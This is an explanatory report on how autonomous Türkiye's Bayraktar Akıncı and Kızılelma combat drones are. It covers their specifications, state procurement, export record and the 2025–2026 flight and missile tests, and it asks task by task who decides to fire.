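# Bayraktar Akıncı and Kızılelma: how autonomous are Türkiye's combat drones?

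## The two aircraft and what autonomy means for them

The Bayraktar Akıncı and the Bayraktar Kızılelma are armed aircraft with no one on board. The private Turkish company Baykar designs and builds both. Akıncı ("raider") is a heavy propeller-driven drone that entered Turkish service in 2021. Kızılelma ("red apple", a Turkish idiom for a prize that is hard to reach) is a jet built like a fighter. The first three reached Türkiye's forces in November 2026. Few countries have anything like it. China's GJ-11 entered service in 2025, but the American and Australian equivalents are not yet in service, as Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s unmanned Kizilelma fighter jet enters military service* (2026) noted.

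Baykar describes both aircraft as autonomous, a word that can mean anything from having a good autopilot to picking their own targets. People still monitor and command the aircraft from a ground control station, over a radio or satellite link. How autonomous the aircraft are depends on how the work is divided between those people and the onboard software, and above all on who decides to fire.

### From the TB2 to a jet

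Baykar dates its founding to 1986 and counts more than 9,000 employees and over 1,000 delivered drones. In *TB2 Bayraktar*, a study for the French think tank IFRI, Péria-Peigné (2023) writes that Özdemir Bayraktar founded the company in 1984 to make car parts and that his son Haluk later joined. Haluk and his brother Selçuk now run the company. Selçuk turned it towards drones, starting with a small hand-launched observation model in 2004. He is Baykar's chairman, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s Kızılelma unmanned fighter jet enters service*, and has been President Erdoğan's son-in-law since 2016. Péria-Peigné reports that the government has given Baykar substantial political support, including against rival Turkish firms.

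The company made its name with the TB2, a light armed drone that first flew in 2014 and drew wide attention in the wars in Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Péria-Peigné is unenthusiastic about the aircraft itself, citing its payload of under 100 kg, its cruising speed of 130 km/h and its lack of a satellite link, which limits it to about 150 km from its control station. It sold because it was adequate and cost less than $5 million. Akıncı addresses the TB2's limits on payload and range, while Kızılelma addresses its low speed.

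Baykar revealed Akıncı in 2018 and first flew it in December 2019. The Turkish armed forces received their first delivery on 29 August 2021, according to Yaylali, writing for the defence publisher Janes. Work on Kızılelma began as early as 2013, but the public first saw it on 20 July 2021, when Baykar released design images of the project, then called MIUS. The aircraft entered the production line on 12 March 2022 and first flew on 14 December that year, according to the company chronology in Anadolu Ajansı's *Türkiye’nin ilk insansız savaş uçağı KIZILELMA envantere girdi*.

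### What each aircraft can do

The figures below come from Baykar's current product pages, *AKINCI* and *KIZILELMA*. The conversions to km/h are approximate, and those for the jet assume flight at 25,000 feet.

| | Akıncı | Kızılelma |
|---|---|---|
| Wingspan and length | 20 m and 12.2 m | 10 m and 14.5 m |
| Maximum take-off weight | 6,000 kg | 8,500 kg |
| Payload | 1,500 kg | 1,500 kg |
| Engines | Two turboprops of 450, 750 or 850 hp each | One turbofan |
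| Cruising and top speed | 150 and 240 knots (280 and 445 km/h) | Mach 0.6 and 0.9 (670 and 1,000 km/h) |
| Operating altitude and ceiling | 30,000 and 40,000 feet | 25,000 and 40,000 feet |
| Endurance | 20+ hours | 3+ hours |
| Reach | 6,000 km range | 500 nautical miles (926 km) combat radius |
| Sensors | Day and infrared cameras, laser designator, radar, signals-intelligence equipment | Electro-optical targeting system, infrared search and track, radar |
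| Control links | Direct radio and satellite | Direct radio and a link beyond line of sight |

Older figures that still circulate differ enough to mislead. During Akıncı's development, Herschelman's *Turkey details Akinci armed UAV programme* reproduced an infographic from SSB, the state's defence procurement agency, that listed a take-off weight of 4,500 kg. By the first delivery, Yaylali gave 5,500 kg, with a payload of 1,350 kg and a top speed of 195 knots. The higher speed Baykar now lists is probably for the version with 850 hp engines, since an older specification on Bayraktar Tech's *Bayraktar Akinci* gives 195 knots for the two smaller engine options.

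Kızılelma has changed more. Janes at one point expected a take-off weight of 6,000 kg, including 1,500 kg of payload. The take-off weight is now 8,500 kg, with the same payload. *Bayraktar Kızılelma*, Bayraktar Tech's product page for Azerbaijan, lists the older figures of 6 tons and five hours' endurance in one place and the newer figures of 8,500 kg and three-plus hours in the next. The aircraft's current maximum speed is Mach 0.9. Many descriptions mention a supersonic Kızılelma, but that is planned for later versions.

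Kızılelma, the jet, has the same payload as Akıncı, and radar is mostly not what sets it apart either. Its fire-control radar, which measures a target's position and movement precisely enough to aim a missile at it, is called Murad and is made by the Turkish electronics company Aselsan. Murad moves its beam electronically instead of by turning an antenna, and it can send course corrections to a missile already in flight, according to TurDef's *Baykar’s Akıncı UCAV Takes Flight with MURAD AESA Radar*. Akıncı flew with the same radar first, in February 2025, as EDR Magazine's *ASELSAN’s MURAD 100-A AESA Fire Control Radar Completes First Flight* records. At that time, The Aviationist's *Turkey’s Akıncı UCAV Flies with MURAD AESA Radar* (2025) still placed Akıncı's air-to-air role in the future. Akıncı can now shoot at other aircraft, having hit a flying target with a Sungur air-defence missile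 in September 2026, as Sabah's *Bayraktar Akıncı hedefini Sungur ile vurdu* (2026) reported from a Baykar statement.

Akıncı cannot catch a fast aircraft or escape from one. An ordinary airliner cruises at nearly twice its top speed. At full speed, Akıncı takes about 40 minutes to fly 300 km, while Kızılelma takes less than 20. The jet can therefore fly out to meet an intruder, take up a firing position, turn away after the shot and keep pace with piloted fighters on the way there and back. Launching at a higher speed also makes a missile fly farther. In *UAV Autonomy in Turkey and Around the World*, Sözübir (2021), who was a drone mission commander in the Turkish gendarmerie, expected Akıncı to have little chance of surviving against jet fighters. He thought its air-to-air use would stay limited, much like that of propeller-driven attack planes and helicopters.

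Kızılelma's design fits the more ambitious role. According to TWZ's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* (2025), it favours performance over a low radar signature, which suggests that Baykar intends it more for air combat than for bombing. The emphasis on performance reduces its endurance, whereas Akıncı can watch one place for most of a day.

### The tasks of a combat flight

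The autonomy of such an aircraft changes from one part of the flight to the next, so a single yes-or-no answer isn't useful. Sözübir had this problem when he tried to place the TB2 on NATO's four-step scale, which runs from remotely controlled to automated, autonomous without learning, and autonomous with learning. No single step fitted, because the airframe, the camera and the munition each worked at a different level.

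It is more useful to judge autonomy task by task than for the aircraft as a whole. A flight can be split into seven tasks: taxiing, take-off and landing; navigation; formation keeping; detecting and tracking targets; choosing a target; authorising fire; and guiding the missile.

Taxi, take-off and navigation are the easiest tasks to hand over to the machine because they are repetitive and success is easy to measure. The aircraft has to follow a runway centreline, climb, hold a route or a circle in shifting wind, and return. Sözübir would call much of this automation, because the machine follows rules that people set beforehand. He reserves "autonomy" for a machine that makes decisions in a situation it has to assess for itself. Baykar uses "autonomous" for both. Sözübir wrote in 2021 that Akıncı can take off and land with no ground control station in the area, which the TB2 of that time could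 not do.

Formation keeping is harder because the reference point moves. Each aircraft must track where the others are, predict where they will be and adjust its own speed and position without overshooting. Baykar sells its software for this as "smart fleet autonomy".

Detecting and tracking means turning radar echoes or infrared spots into a list of objects, each with a position, speed and heading. Computers already do most of this in piloted fighters, and no pilot could do it by hand. To choose a target, a person or a computer has to conclude that an object on that list is hostile, that the law and the rules of engagement permit an attack on it, and that it is worth a missile. A radar track alone is not enough to decide this, because much of the relevant information (whose aircraft it is, what else is in the area, what the politicians have allowed) comes from elsewhere.

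Authorising fire means giving permission to launch. This report treats it separately from choosing the target because software can propose a target and still wait for a human to approve the launch. The two steps are easy to confuse because the same person often does both within a few seconds.

The last task, guiding the missile, has been partly automatic for decades. In the final phase of flight, an active-radar missile switches on its own small radar, finds the target and steers into it without human help. *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (Barrie, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), a paper for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, uses this case as an example of a machine making decisions in a narrow context, in contrast to the broad judgement that picking targets would need.

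Baykar's data sheets for both aircraft use "autonomous" to describe take-off, cruise, landing and taxi, and Akıncı's also applies it to the flight-control system. Neither sheet lists autonomous target selection or firing. Akıncı's sheet promises "Enhanced Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence" without naming a task, and SSB's *Turkish Defence Industry Product Catalogue* was just as vague in promising a drone "much smarter and aware of its operating environment". Akıncı's ground control station has one console for a pilot and another for a payload operator, who works the sensors. The software may be able to do more than Baykar lists in its specifications.

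### Who approves the shot

Three terms describe a person's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only if a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can act by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets, and no one can approve or stop individual attacks.

The American Patriot air-defence system can operate under either of the first two arrangements with the same radar, launcher and missile. Sözübir, drawing on the work of the defence analyst Paul Scharre, describes a manual mode in which Patriot holds fire until an operator authorises the engagement, and an automatic mode in which it fires unless the operator halts it. In automatic mode, Patriot will therefore fire even if the operator is not paying attention.

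There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. Most people borrow the wording of a Pentagon directive, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises. The directive's "in the loop" category is a little looser than the one above: a person must have selected the target, but may select a "specific target group" instead of a single object. A missile that homes by itself on a target a human picked still counts as in the loop. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues for dropping the loop vocabulary because it falsely implies that a person is watching continuously. The objection is fair, but the terms remain useful if they are used only to describe what happens when the human does nothing.

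In a TB2 strike, as Sözübir describes it, much of the mission runs automatically, but a person decides whether to fire. The drone takes off by itself, follows its route and circles over an area for hours. A payload operator on the ground steers the camera, finds the target and marks it with a laser, and a person presses the fire button. The munition then follows the laser spot down on its own. Nobody can deactivate it after launch, but the operator can still move the spot to send it somewhere safer. Software does the flying and most of the guiding, which take up nearly all the mission's hours, but there is a human in the loop because people find and choose the target and authorise the shot. There would still be a human in the loop if a radar that tracks a dozen objects automatically replaced the hand-steered camera, as long as the launch command waited for a person's consent.

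That consent can depend more on policy than on engineering. The American company Anduril marketed its Altius drones, which can carry out an entire mission cycle, as having an operator "on the loop". Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Someone watching one of these drones attack could not tell from the flight alone whether an operator had approved the target, and the same is true of any film of a Turkish missile test.

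As of late 2021, Barrie and colleagues judged that all armed drones then in service needed people to select, identify and engage targets. Kızılelma had not yet flown, and those drones mostly attacked ground targets, where an operator may have hours to decide. Air combat allows far less time. Sözübir worried that even a lag of milliseconds in the picture reaching the operator would favour a pilot who sees the fight directly, and that the connection might fail altogether. An enemy has good reason to jam it. An aircraft that loses its link can still fly itself home, but it cannot fire if a person must approve each shot.

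## State backing, deliveries and service record

The Turkish state operates both aircraft and sets the requirements for what it buys, so it partly decides whether a drone must wait for a person's consent before firing. It buys through an agency called SSB. According to SSB's *About Us*, the government founded the agency in 1985 to build up a domestic arms industry, put it under the president in December 2017 and gave it its present name in July 2018. SSB signs contracts, arranges financing, pays advances and makes loans to manufacturers, commissions prototypes, coordinates exports and checks that deliveries match the contract. The service that will use the weapon provides the technical specifications. Any rule that a human must approve each launch would therefore probably be in a specification or in the air force's own orders, neither of which is public.

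President Erdoğan, who is also the father-in-law of Baykar's chairman, heads the committee that decides what to buy. Several ministers, the chief of the general staff and the head of SSB also sit on it, according to SSB's *2026 Yılı Performans Programı* (2026). The money comes mainly from a special fund outside the general budget. SSB's *2026 Yılı Kurumsal Mali Durum ve Beklentiler Raporu* puts the agency's own 2026 budget at only about 1.55 billion lira, with 84% going to salaries and social security. The agency runs some 1,400 projects, so its budget doesn't show how much the state spends on either drone.

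### Who paid for the aircraft

Akıncı was a state project from early on. Baykar's *Bayraktar AKINCI Surpasses 100,000 Flight Hours* (2025) says the work was "conducted under the leadership of" SSB, and there is good evidence for that. SSB itself published the drone's early specifications. In September 2020 it sent a delegation to the critical design review, a meeting to examine the detailed design before production. The General Staff, the Interior Ministry, the gendarmerie and the police also sent people, according to the defence magazine C4Defence. Daily Sabah's *Turkey's rising defense industry enables assist-free operations* (2021) reported that İsmail Demir, then head of SSB, said in February 2021 that mass production had begun.

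By contrast, Baykar says it developed Kızılelma entirely with its own resources. This is partly a stock claim, because the press release that credits SSB with leading Akıncı also says Baykar has paid for all its projects itself since it was founded. Both statements could be true if SSB set the requirements and promised to buy the aircraft while Baykar paid for development, but Baykar has not broken down the costs of either project in its announcements.

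The company could probably have afforded it. Baykar said in a statement carried by Anadolu Ajansı that it exported $2.2 billion worth of goods in 2025 and that exports bring in about 90% of its revenue. That implies total revenue of around $2.4 billion.

The state supplied much of what turns the jet into a weapon, so "entirely" is still too strong. The radar comes from Aselsan, which the Turkish Armed Forces Foundation set up. The radar-guided missile comes from TÜBİTAK SAGE, a state research institute that calls it "our" missile in *A Historic Moment*. The air force provided F-16s and the use of its base at Merzifon for the missile test of November 2025. The state then took the first three aircraft.

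A presidential decree of September 2019 also provided for state aid towards Baykar's drone plant in Istanbul, and a later amendment extended the eligible area to Edirne and Tekirdağ, according to TurDef's *Baykar May Receive Incentive Support*. Baykar tests Kızılelma at Çorlu, in Tekirdağ province, according to its *Bayraktar KIZILELMA Performs Formation Flight Using Smart Fleet Autonomy* (2025). TurDef gives no amounts and writes only that Baykar "may" benefit, so the size of any aid is unclear.

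It seems most likely that Baykar paid for the airframe, the flight software and the prototypes, while publicly backed bodies developed the radar and the missile. This division also matters for autonomy, because Baykar's software flies the aircraft and keeps it in formation, but the equipment that finds airborne targets and the missile that homes in on them come from other organisations.

No SSB contract, order quantity or price for Kızılelma appears to be public. SSB's *Unmanned Combat Aircraft Projects* describes a programme for fast, agile, hard-to-detect drones that can attack air and ground targets, but it doesn't name an aircraft. The description fits Kızılelma, but it could also cover Anka-3, a jet drone from Turkish Aerospace. SSB did announce a quantity when it ordered the Gökbey helicopter in July 2025, saying it would deliver 57, but it did not disclose the price, Jennings (2025)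 reported in *IDEF 2025*.

Akıncı procurement is hardly more transparent, despite SSB's leading role. Türkiye has never disclosed how many it has bought. The defence publisher Shephard estimates 24 deliveries between 2021 and 2026. It also estimates a cost of $25 million per aircraft, based on the drone's take-off weight because the real price is unknown.

### Sanctions and engines

In December 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on SSB and several of its officials because Türkiye had bought Russian S-400 air-defence missiles. The sanctions include a ban on US export licences for goods going to SSB. Al-Monitor cites them as the main example of the Western restrictions that pushed Türkiye to build aircraft like Kızılelma at home.

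The dates only partly support this. Akıncı first flew a year before the sanctions, and Baykar began working towards a jet in 2013. SSB traces the push for a national arms industry to the embargo that followed Türkiye's military operation in Cyprus in 1974. The 2020 sanctions made an old policy more urgent. They may not last much longer, because President Trump said on 7 July 2026 that he would lift them (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). But they were still in place on 2 October, when he gave no timetable for removing them (Hürriyet Daily News, *Trump sees no obstacle to lifting Türkiye sanctions*).

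Engines are the weak point in the policy. SSB's early plan was to power Akıncı with two Turkish PD-222 diesels, which Herschelman described as the product of a partnership with the American company General Electric. Those engines would have been small for the aircraft Akıncı became. Shephard lists a related model at 220 hp, and the weakest engine Baykar now lists for Akıncı has 450 hp. Shephard names two Ukrainian turboprops, the AI-450T and the MS500, among the engines that can power it.

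Kızılelma also started out with Ukrainian engines. In 2021 Baykar signed contracts with the Ukrainian company Ivchenko-Progress for two turbofans, according to the industry association SAHA Istanbul, which expected the AI-25TLT to go into the first model and the AI-322F into the second. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began within months, making the supply risky. In October 2024 Haluk Bayraktar, Baykar's chief executive, said the company would invest $300 million over five years in its own engines, including one for each aircraft. In its statement on the first Kızılelma deliveries, Baykar named the makers of the radar and the missile but didn't mention the engine, so it is unclear how much the company still depends on Ukrainian engines.

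### SSB's plans for autonomy

In his 2021 interview, Demir also said, in Daily Sabah's paraphrase, that Turkish drones would soon be able to fire at targets on their own. This is the most direct statement from SSB's leadership on whether a person or the drone fires. However, he did not tie the remark to a particular aircraft, and "on their own" leaves open whether a person would first approve the target or be able to stop the attack.

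The agency's current project descriptions are more restrained. SSB's *Tactical, Operational and Strategic UAV Projects* describes long-endurance armed drones, the class that includes Akıncı, as attacking "under satellite control". This implies a link to people on the ground but does not specify what they decide.

SSB also has its own swarm project, Toraman, which aims to combine uncrewed aircraft, land vehicles and boats into one group that carries out missions autonomously. According to SSB's *Joint Swarm Capability Acquisition (Toraman) Project*, people would plan the missions and monitor every vehicle's position and condition from a single ground control station. A small crew cannot steer many vehicles individually, so the vehicles would have to control most of their own movement and spacing. SSB's description does not connect Toraman with Akıncı or Kızılelma. It includes no weapons, so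 the swarm could be for reconnaissance.

### Akıncı's service record

Baykar says the Akıncı fleet had passed 100,000 flight hours by 11 March 2025. That averages about three aircraft in the air at any moment over the three and a half years since the first delivery, including those of foreign customers. After the earthquakes of February 2023, according to Baykar, nine Akıncıs flew continuously to help with search, coordination and damage assessment. In 2024, two Akıncıs flew the 1,022 km from Tekirdağ to northern Cyprus in about three hours.

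The Turkish army received the Akıncı on 16 April 2026, joining the air force and other Turkish security organisations that already had it. The defence ministry did not disclose how many the army received or where it would base them (Jennings, 2026, *Akinci UAS inducted into Turkish Army*).

The Akıncı's best-known mission was the search for a helicopter carrying Iran's president, Ebrahim Raisi, which crashed in the mountains on 19 May 2024. Türkiye sent the drone at Iran's request. Baykar says it descended as low as 300 feet in fog and strong wind, found the wreck with its night-vision equipment and other sensors, and passed the coordinates to the Iranian authorities. Iran's military disputed this within days and credited its own drones and ground teams. Even if Baykar's account is correct, the flight is evidence of good sensors and long range rather than autonomy. Baykar does not claim that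 software recognised the wreck, and a payload operator watching an infrared picture could have done so.

Baykar had export agreements for Akıncı with 11 countries in March 2025 and 16 by November 2026. Shephard identifies 13 foreign customers and estimates that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates account for 159 of roughly 209 aircraft ordered. The Saudi deal dates from July 2023. Haluk Bayraktar called it the largest defence and aviation export contract in Türkiye's history, though the Saudi minister who announced it gave no number, according to Jennings in *Saudi signs for Akinci UAVs in record deal with Turkey*. Shephard has recorded no deliveries to Saudi Arabia so far.

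The combat record consists mostly of losses, because wreckage is easier to document than a successful strike. Sözübir doubted that Akıncı would survive against jet fighters, but in Sudan a paramilitary force has shot it down from the ground. The Rapid Support Forces, which are fighting the Sudanese army, announced in July 2025 that they had shot one down, and by October the reported total was four. The New York Times later verified that they had brought down at least four Akıncıs belonging to Egypt. Shephard counts these separately from the earlier four, which it treats as Sudanese, although the reports may overlap.

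There is less evidence about other cases. Mali appears to have lost two of its eight aircraft in 2025, and one with Libyan markings crashed in January of that year. The Sudanese army said it shot down an Akıncı owned by the Emirates in March 2026. Iran, a hostile party, alleged to the UN Security Council that the Emirates had used the drone to attack Iranian islands. None of these accounts describes how the operators chose their targets or who authorised the strikes.

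### What flight hours reveal about autonomy

Most of what is known about Akıncı's crews comes from the layout of the ground control station. Shephard lists consoles for the pilot, payload operator and radar, along with tactical radios, all in a shelter built to NATO specifications. The crew can choose between fully automatic and semi-automatic flight. In July 2022, photographs showed Azerbaijani soldiers learning to operate the drone at Çorlu.

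This layout fits the TB2 pattern, in which software flies the aircraft and people operate the sensors and weapons, but it doesn't prove that Akıncı works the same way in every mission. The automatic mode controls flight, so its presence doesn't show whether the drone may fire without permission.

Flight hours are a weak measure of autonomy for a similar reason. An hour counts the same whether the autopilot flew unaided or a pilot corrected the course every minute. A total of 100,000 hours does suggest that the routine automation is dependable, since drones that often lost their way or botched landings would be unlikely to have flown that much. It would be more informative to know how many aircraft one crew can handle, how often people override the software, and what the drone does when its link fails, but Baykar's announcements do not include this information.

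### The first Kızılelmas

Baykar delivered three Kızılelmas on 19 November 2026, after they passed acceptance tests. The company said the aircraft had started active duty, Anadolu Ajansı reported. The delivery was later than planned, as Baykar's head of flight training and testing had spoken of delivering two production aircraft in the first quarter of the year, according to TurDef's *Two KIZILELMA Unmanned Fighters Set for Delivery in 2026*.

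The programme had by then completed 600 test and training flights, about three a week over almost four years, shared among at least five prototypes. If each had lasted three hours, the total would be 1,800 flight hours, less than 2% of what Akıncı had logged by March 2025. The jet is much newer than Akıncı, and its first operators will still be learning what it does well.

SSB's head, Haluk Görgün, responded the same day. In January he had listed the first Kızılelma deliveries among the defence sector's targets for 2026, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish defense industry eyes major 2026 milestones* (2026) reported. In his message, he congratulated "the Baykar family", the engineers and the technicians, and spoke of a 20-year dream come true, the same words Selçuk Bayraktar used. The full text, in DHA's *Savunma Sanayi Başkanı Görgün*, does not mention an SSB contract or any role for the agency.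 This is consistent with Baykar's account of a private project, though a congratulatory post would be unlikely to include procurement details.

Görgün also repeated Baykar's claim that Kızılelma is the first aircraft of its kind in the world to enter service. This is hard to reconcile with China's GJ-11, a jet-powered combat drone that Al-Monitor reports has been in service since 2025. Some of the disagreement is about wording. The Turkish term in the announcement, *insansız savaş uçağı*, literally means "uncrewed war aircraft", which also describes the GJ-11. English reports translated it as "unmanned fighter jet", and Baykar's claim is stronger on that wording, since the GJ-11 is a flying wing that China designed mainly for strikes on the surface, while Kızılelma has a fighter's shape and radar. Kızılelma may therefore be the first uncrewed jet in service with air combat as a main role,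 but it is not the first uncrewed combat jet to enter service.

Indonesia is the first foreign buyer of the Kızılelma. On 6 May 2026 Baykar and the Indonesian company Republikorp announced an agreement for 12 aircraft, with deliveries from 2028. According to Kadidal and Sharma (2026), in *SAHA 2026*, a Baykar spokesperson said the deal could grow to 48 aircraft. Shephard's *Indonesia strengthens Turkish defence ties with Kizilelma drone order* instead describes an option for 48 more, which would make 60. The plans include a maintenance centre in Indonesia, and Shephard expects Republikorp to take part in production. Republikorp already has a joint venture with Baykar, agreed in February 2025, to build the Akıncı in Indonesia. Shephard puts Indonesia's Akıncı order at nine aircraft and had recorded no deliveries by late October 2026.

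## What the flight tests showed

Three sets of tests bear on how autonomous Kızılelma is. In November 2025 it shot down a target drone, and a month later two Kızılelmas flew in formation. In May 2026 the crew of an Italian jet commanded a Kızılelma in flight. Software did much of the flying in the formation tests, and Baykar has been fairly open about this. Only the November test involved a decision to fire, and Baykar's account leaves out who made it.

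### A missile shot, from detection to impact

Baykar rehearsed the shot in a test dated 19 November 2025. Kızılelma flew from Çorlu with two Turkish F-16s, one in close formation with it and the other acting as the target. According to Baykar's *Historic Trial for Bayraktar Kızılelma* (2025), the drone's Murad radar detected the target F-16 at 30 miles (48 km) and locked on, continuously measuring the jet's position and speed. The drone passed those measurements to a Gökdoğan, TÜBİTAK SAGE's radar-guided missile, under its wing.

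The missile stayed on the aircraft. It was inert, and engineers used the data to model the path a live one would have taken (Turkish Minute, 2025). The "direct hit" Baykar announced was therefore a prediction. The test's achievement was getting the radar, the aircraft and the missile to exchange data in flight, a necessary step before firing a live round.

The live shot took place on 29 November off Sinop, on the Black Sea coast (TWZ dates it to the 28th). Kızılelma's fifth prototype detected and tracked a jet-powered target drone with its Murad radar, according to Baykar's *A New Chapter in Aviation History!* (2025). TWZ noted that the tracking data could also have come from Kızılelma's own infrared sensor, or over a data link from the F-16s flying nearby. Baykar's version seems more likely, since the same prototype had tracked an F-16 with the same radar ten days earlier.

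The next step was to identify the object. Aselsan told Yaylali that the drone's friend-or-foe system was active during the engagement (*Kizilelma UCAV demonstrates BVR combat capability with Gökdogan missile*). Such a system sends out a coded signal, and friendly aircraft reply automatically. An aircraft that doesn't reply could be an enemy, an airliner or a friend with a broken transponder. Five friendly F-16s and an Akıncı were in the air for the test, but Aselsan did not explain whether software used their replies to rule them out.

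The planners had already chosen what Kızılelma would hit by putting a single target drone into a firing area, so nobody had to choose a target during the flight. The test did not include the hard part of that choice, which is working out whose aircraft it is and whether an attack is lawful.

In its one sentence on the launch, Baykar says that Kızılelma fired after the radar had marked the target. This doesn't show whether the drone or a person decided to fire, since people also say that an F-16 fired a missile when its pilot did. Militarnyi's *Kizilelma UAV Becomes First to Successfully Use Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile* (2025), which drew on Baykar's announcement and a Turkish defence outlet, went further, describing the drone as having "independently detected and engaged" the target. Baykar did not use the word "independently" in its release, and the word may mean only that the drone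 relied on its own radar.

Baykar did not say who authorised the shot, and neither did TWZ or Yaylali in *Turkey’s Kızılelma combat drone hits test target in all-Turkish setup* (Defense News, 2025). The air force commander and Selçuk Bayraktar watched from F-16 cockpits, but Baykar does not say either had a role in the launch.

After launch, the Gökdoğan missile climbed, because flying through high, thin air saves energy and extends its range. Gökdoğan can also lock on after launch, so an aircraft can fire it before the missile's own radar has found the target (The Aviationist, 2025). A camera on the target drone filmed the missile arriving almost head-on. Turkish F-16s have fired the same missile, so this last stage of the test shows how well Gökdoğan works but little about Kızılelma.

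Baykar calls the missile "beyond visual range", and its stated range is more than 65 km. The company did not give the distance of the Sinop shot in its release, so it is hard to judge how much the shot demanded of the radar.

Baykar also presented the flight as a demonstration of crewed–uncrewed teaming, because Kızılelma flew in formation with the F-16s. This is weak evidence of teaming, because a good pilot can hold position beside a drone that just flies straight and level, and the footage doesn't show which aircraft was adjusting to the other.

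### Two Kızılelmas in formation

The test of 27 December 2025 removed that ambiguity, since neither aircraft had a pilot on board. The third and fifth Kızılelma prototypes took off from Çorlu one after the other and joined up in close formation. Baykar credits the formation flight to its smart fleet autonomy software, which it also calls an "autonomous combat pilot". A Kızılelma had flown in formation with an Akıncı in April 2023, but this was the first time Baykar had flown two Kızılelmas in formation.

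Position reports sent between the two aircraft quickly go out of date. At its cruising speed of about 670 km/h, Kızılelma covers 186 metres every second. If a report takes a tenth of a second to arrive, the sender has already moved almost 19 metres, which is more than its own length. The receiving aircraft's software therefore has to calculate where the other aircraft is now from its reported position, speed and direction of turn.

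Turns make this harder. The aircraft on the outside has farther to go and must speed up to keep its place. In a turn with a radius of 3.5 km, an aircraft 50 metres outside its leader has to fly about 1.4% faster. That sounds trivial, but without the extra speed it would drop back some 27 metres in ten seconds. A jet engine also takes time to respond, so the software has to add power early and take it off again before the aircraft overshoots. (The distances here are only illustrative, as Baykar has not published the spacing it flew.)

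The software also has to detect when the formation is going wrong and break formation safely. Baykar has not disclosed how the software does this, or whether the aircraft relied on satellite navigation, messages from each other or sensors that tracked the neighbouring jet. The method matters in a war because an enemy can jam satellite signals and radio links much more easily than a camera.

Baykar says the software lets several aircraft position themselves and carry out joint missions "under a single leader's command". The company doesn't say whether the leader is a person or one of the aircraft, and the test is consistent with either.

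The two jets then flew a combat air patrol, in which fighters stay in the air over an area so that they can quickly meet an intruder. The prototypes followed a route that people had set in advance. No intruder appeared, so the software did not have to detect one, decide which jet should go after it or judge whether to leave the route. People also monitored the whole test closely, though Baykar does not mention whether they had to step in. Baykar concluded that its aircraft can carry out air defence missions as part of an autonomous fleet, which goes well beyond what it tested.

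### Handing control to a pilot in the air

In May 2026, Baykar and the Italian aerospace company Leonardo flew the K-SWARM trials at Çorlu to test whether the crew of a piloted jet could command a Kızılelma from the cockpit. The jet was an M-346F, the light-fighter version of Leonardo's two-seat M-346 trainer. An Italian Air Force trainer followed as a safety aircraft.

The fullest account comes from a briefing at the Farnborough air show that July, reported in The Aviationist's *Leonardo and Baykar Share Details of K-SWARM Test with M-346F and Kizilelma* (2026). Kızılelma taxied, took off and flew to the M-346 autonomously, using smart fleet autonomy for the join-up. The ground control station was still in charge at that point, and the M-346 crew took over only after the station's operators approved. This sequence means that the two crews should never give the drone conflicting commands,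 and that people on the ground decide when to hand over control.

Leonardo says the crew then had "full control", which meant giving the uncrewed aircraft commands rather than steering them by hand. One cockpit screen showed where the uncrewed aircraft were, another let the crew select a formation and a third was for the training scenario. When the crew selected a formation, Kızılelma's software worked out how to get into position and flew the aircraft there. The aircraft also changed places, separated and rejoined on command.

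This split is sensible because a pilot who had to fly a second aircraft by hand would have little attention left for the first. It is also the clearest evidence so far of a person and Kızılelma's software sharing a task, with the person deciding what the aircraft should do and the software working out how. Leonardo itself places the work at an early stage, saying in a statement quoted by Kington (2026), in *Leonardo, Baykar tout in-flight control of Kizilelma drone from a M-346 jet*, that it expects uncrewed systems to "incrementally shift from remote piloting to autonomy".

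Losing the link is especially dangerous in formation, because the pilots of the crewed aircraft can no longer tell the drone flying close to them to move away. The drone needs a manoeuvre prepared in advance that takes it clear in a direction the crew can predict. Before the live flights, Leonardo worked through such separation manoeuvres in a full M-346 simulator in Italy connected to its laboratories. It also protected the link with software meant to stop an enemy from cutting it or sending false signals. Neither company has reported deliberately breaking the link in flight to see what Kızılelma would do.

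Accounts differ on how many Kızılelmas took part. The Aviationist reported from Farnborough that the M-346 took control of two. Kington listed one, as did Jennings (2026) in *Baykar, Leonardo demonstrate CUC-T under K-Swarm programme* and Anadolu Agency's report on the same Farnborough briefing, *Baykar ve Leonardo, insanlı ve insansız savaş uçaklarının uçuş testlerinin perde arkasını*. Some of the confusion may come from Leonardo's announcement in March that it planned to have one M-346 control two drones (Army Recognition, 2026). Baykar could also have used two aircraft on different flights. The number matters because commanding two drones at once would test whether a crew can divide its attention, and whether the drones can keep clear of each other as well as of the M-346.

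The table shows who or what performed each task in these tests, as far as the companies have disclosed it.

| Task | F-16 lock, Nov 2025 | Sinop shot, Nov 2025 | Two-jet formation, Dec 2025 | K-SWARM, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, take-off, landing | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Software for taxi and take-off; landing not stated |
| Navigation | Not stated | Not stated | Software, on a route set by people | Software for the join-up |
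| Formation keeping | Not stated | Not stated | Software | Pilots chose, software flew |
| Detecting and tracking | Onboard radar | Onboard radar, by Baykar's account | Not reported | Not reported |
| Choosing a target | Test planners | Test planners | No target | No target reported |
| Authorising fire | Not stated (simulated) | Not stated | No shot | No shot reported |
| Guiding the missile | Computer model | Missile | No shot | No shot reported |

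### Weapons tests

Over much of the past year, Baykar has also shown that its aircraft can carry and release different weapons. Kızılelma dropped its first guided bombs in October 2025. Baykar's *Bayraktar Kızılelma Strikes with Supersonic Missile*, dated 13 July 2026, reports that a production aircraft fired a supersonic JET-230 missile at a target at sea from more than 120 km away. Hürriyet Daily News' *Bayraktar KIZILELMA completes supersonic missile firing test* dates the flight to 11 July.

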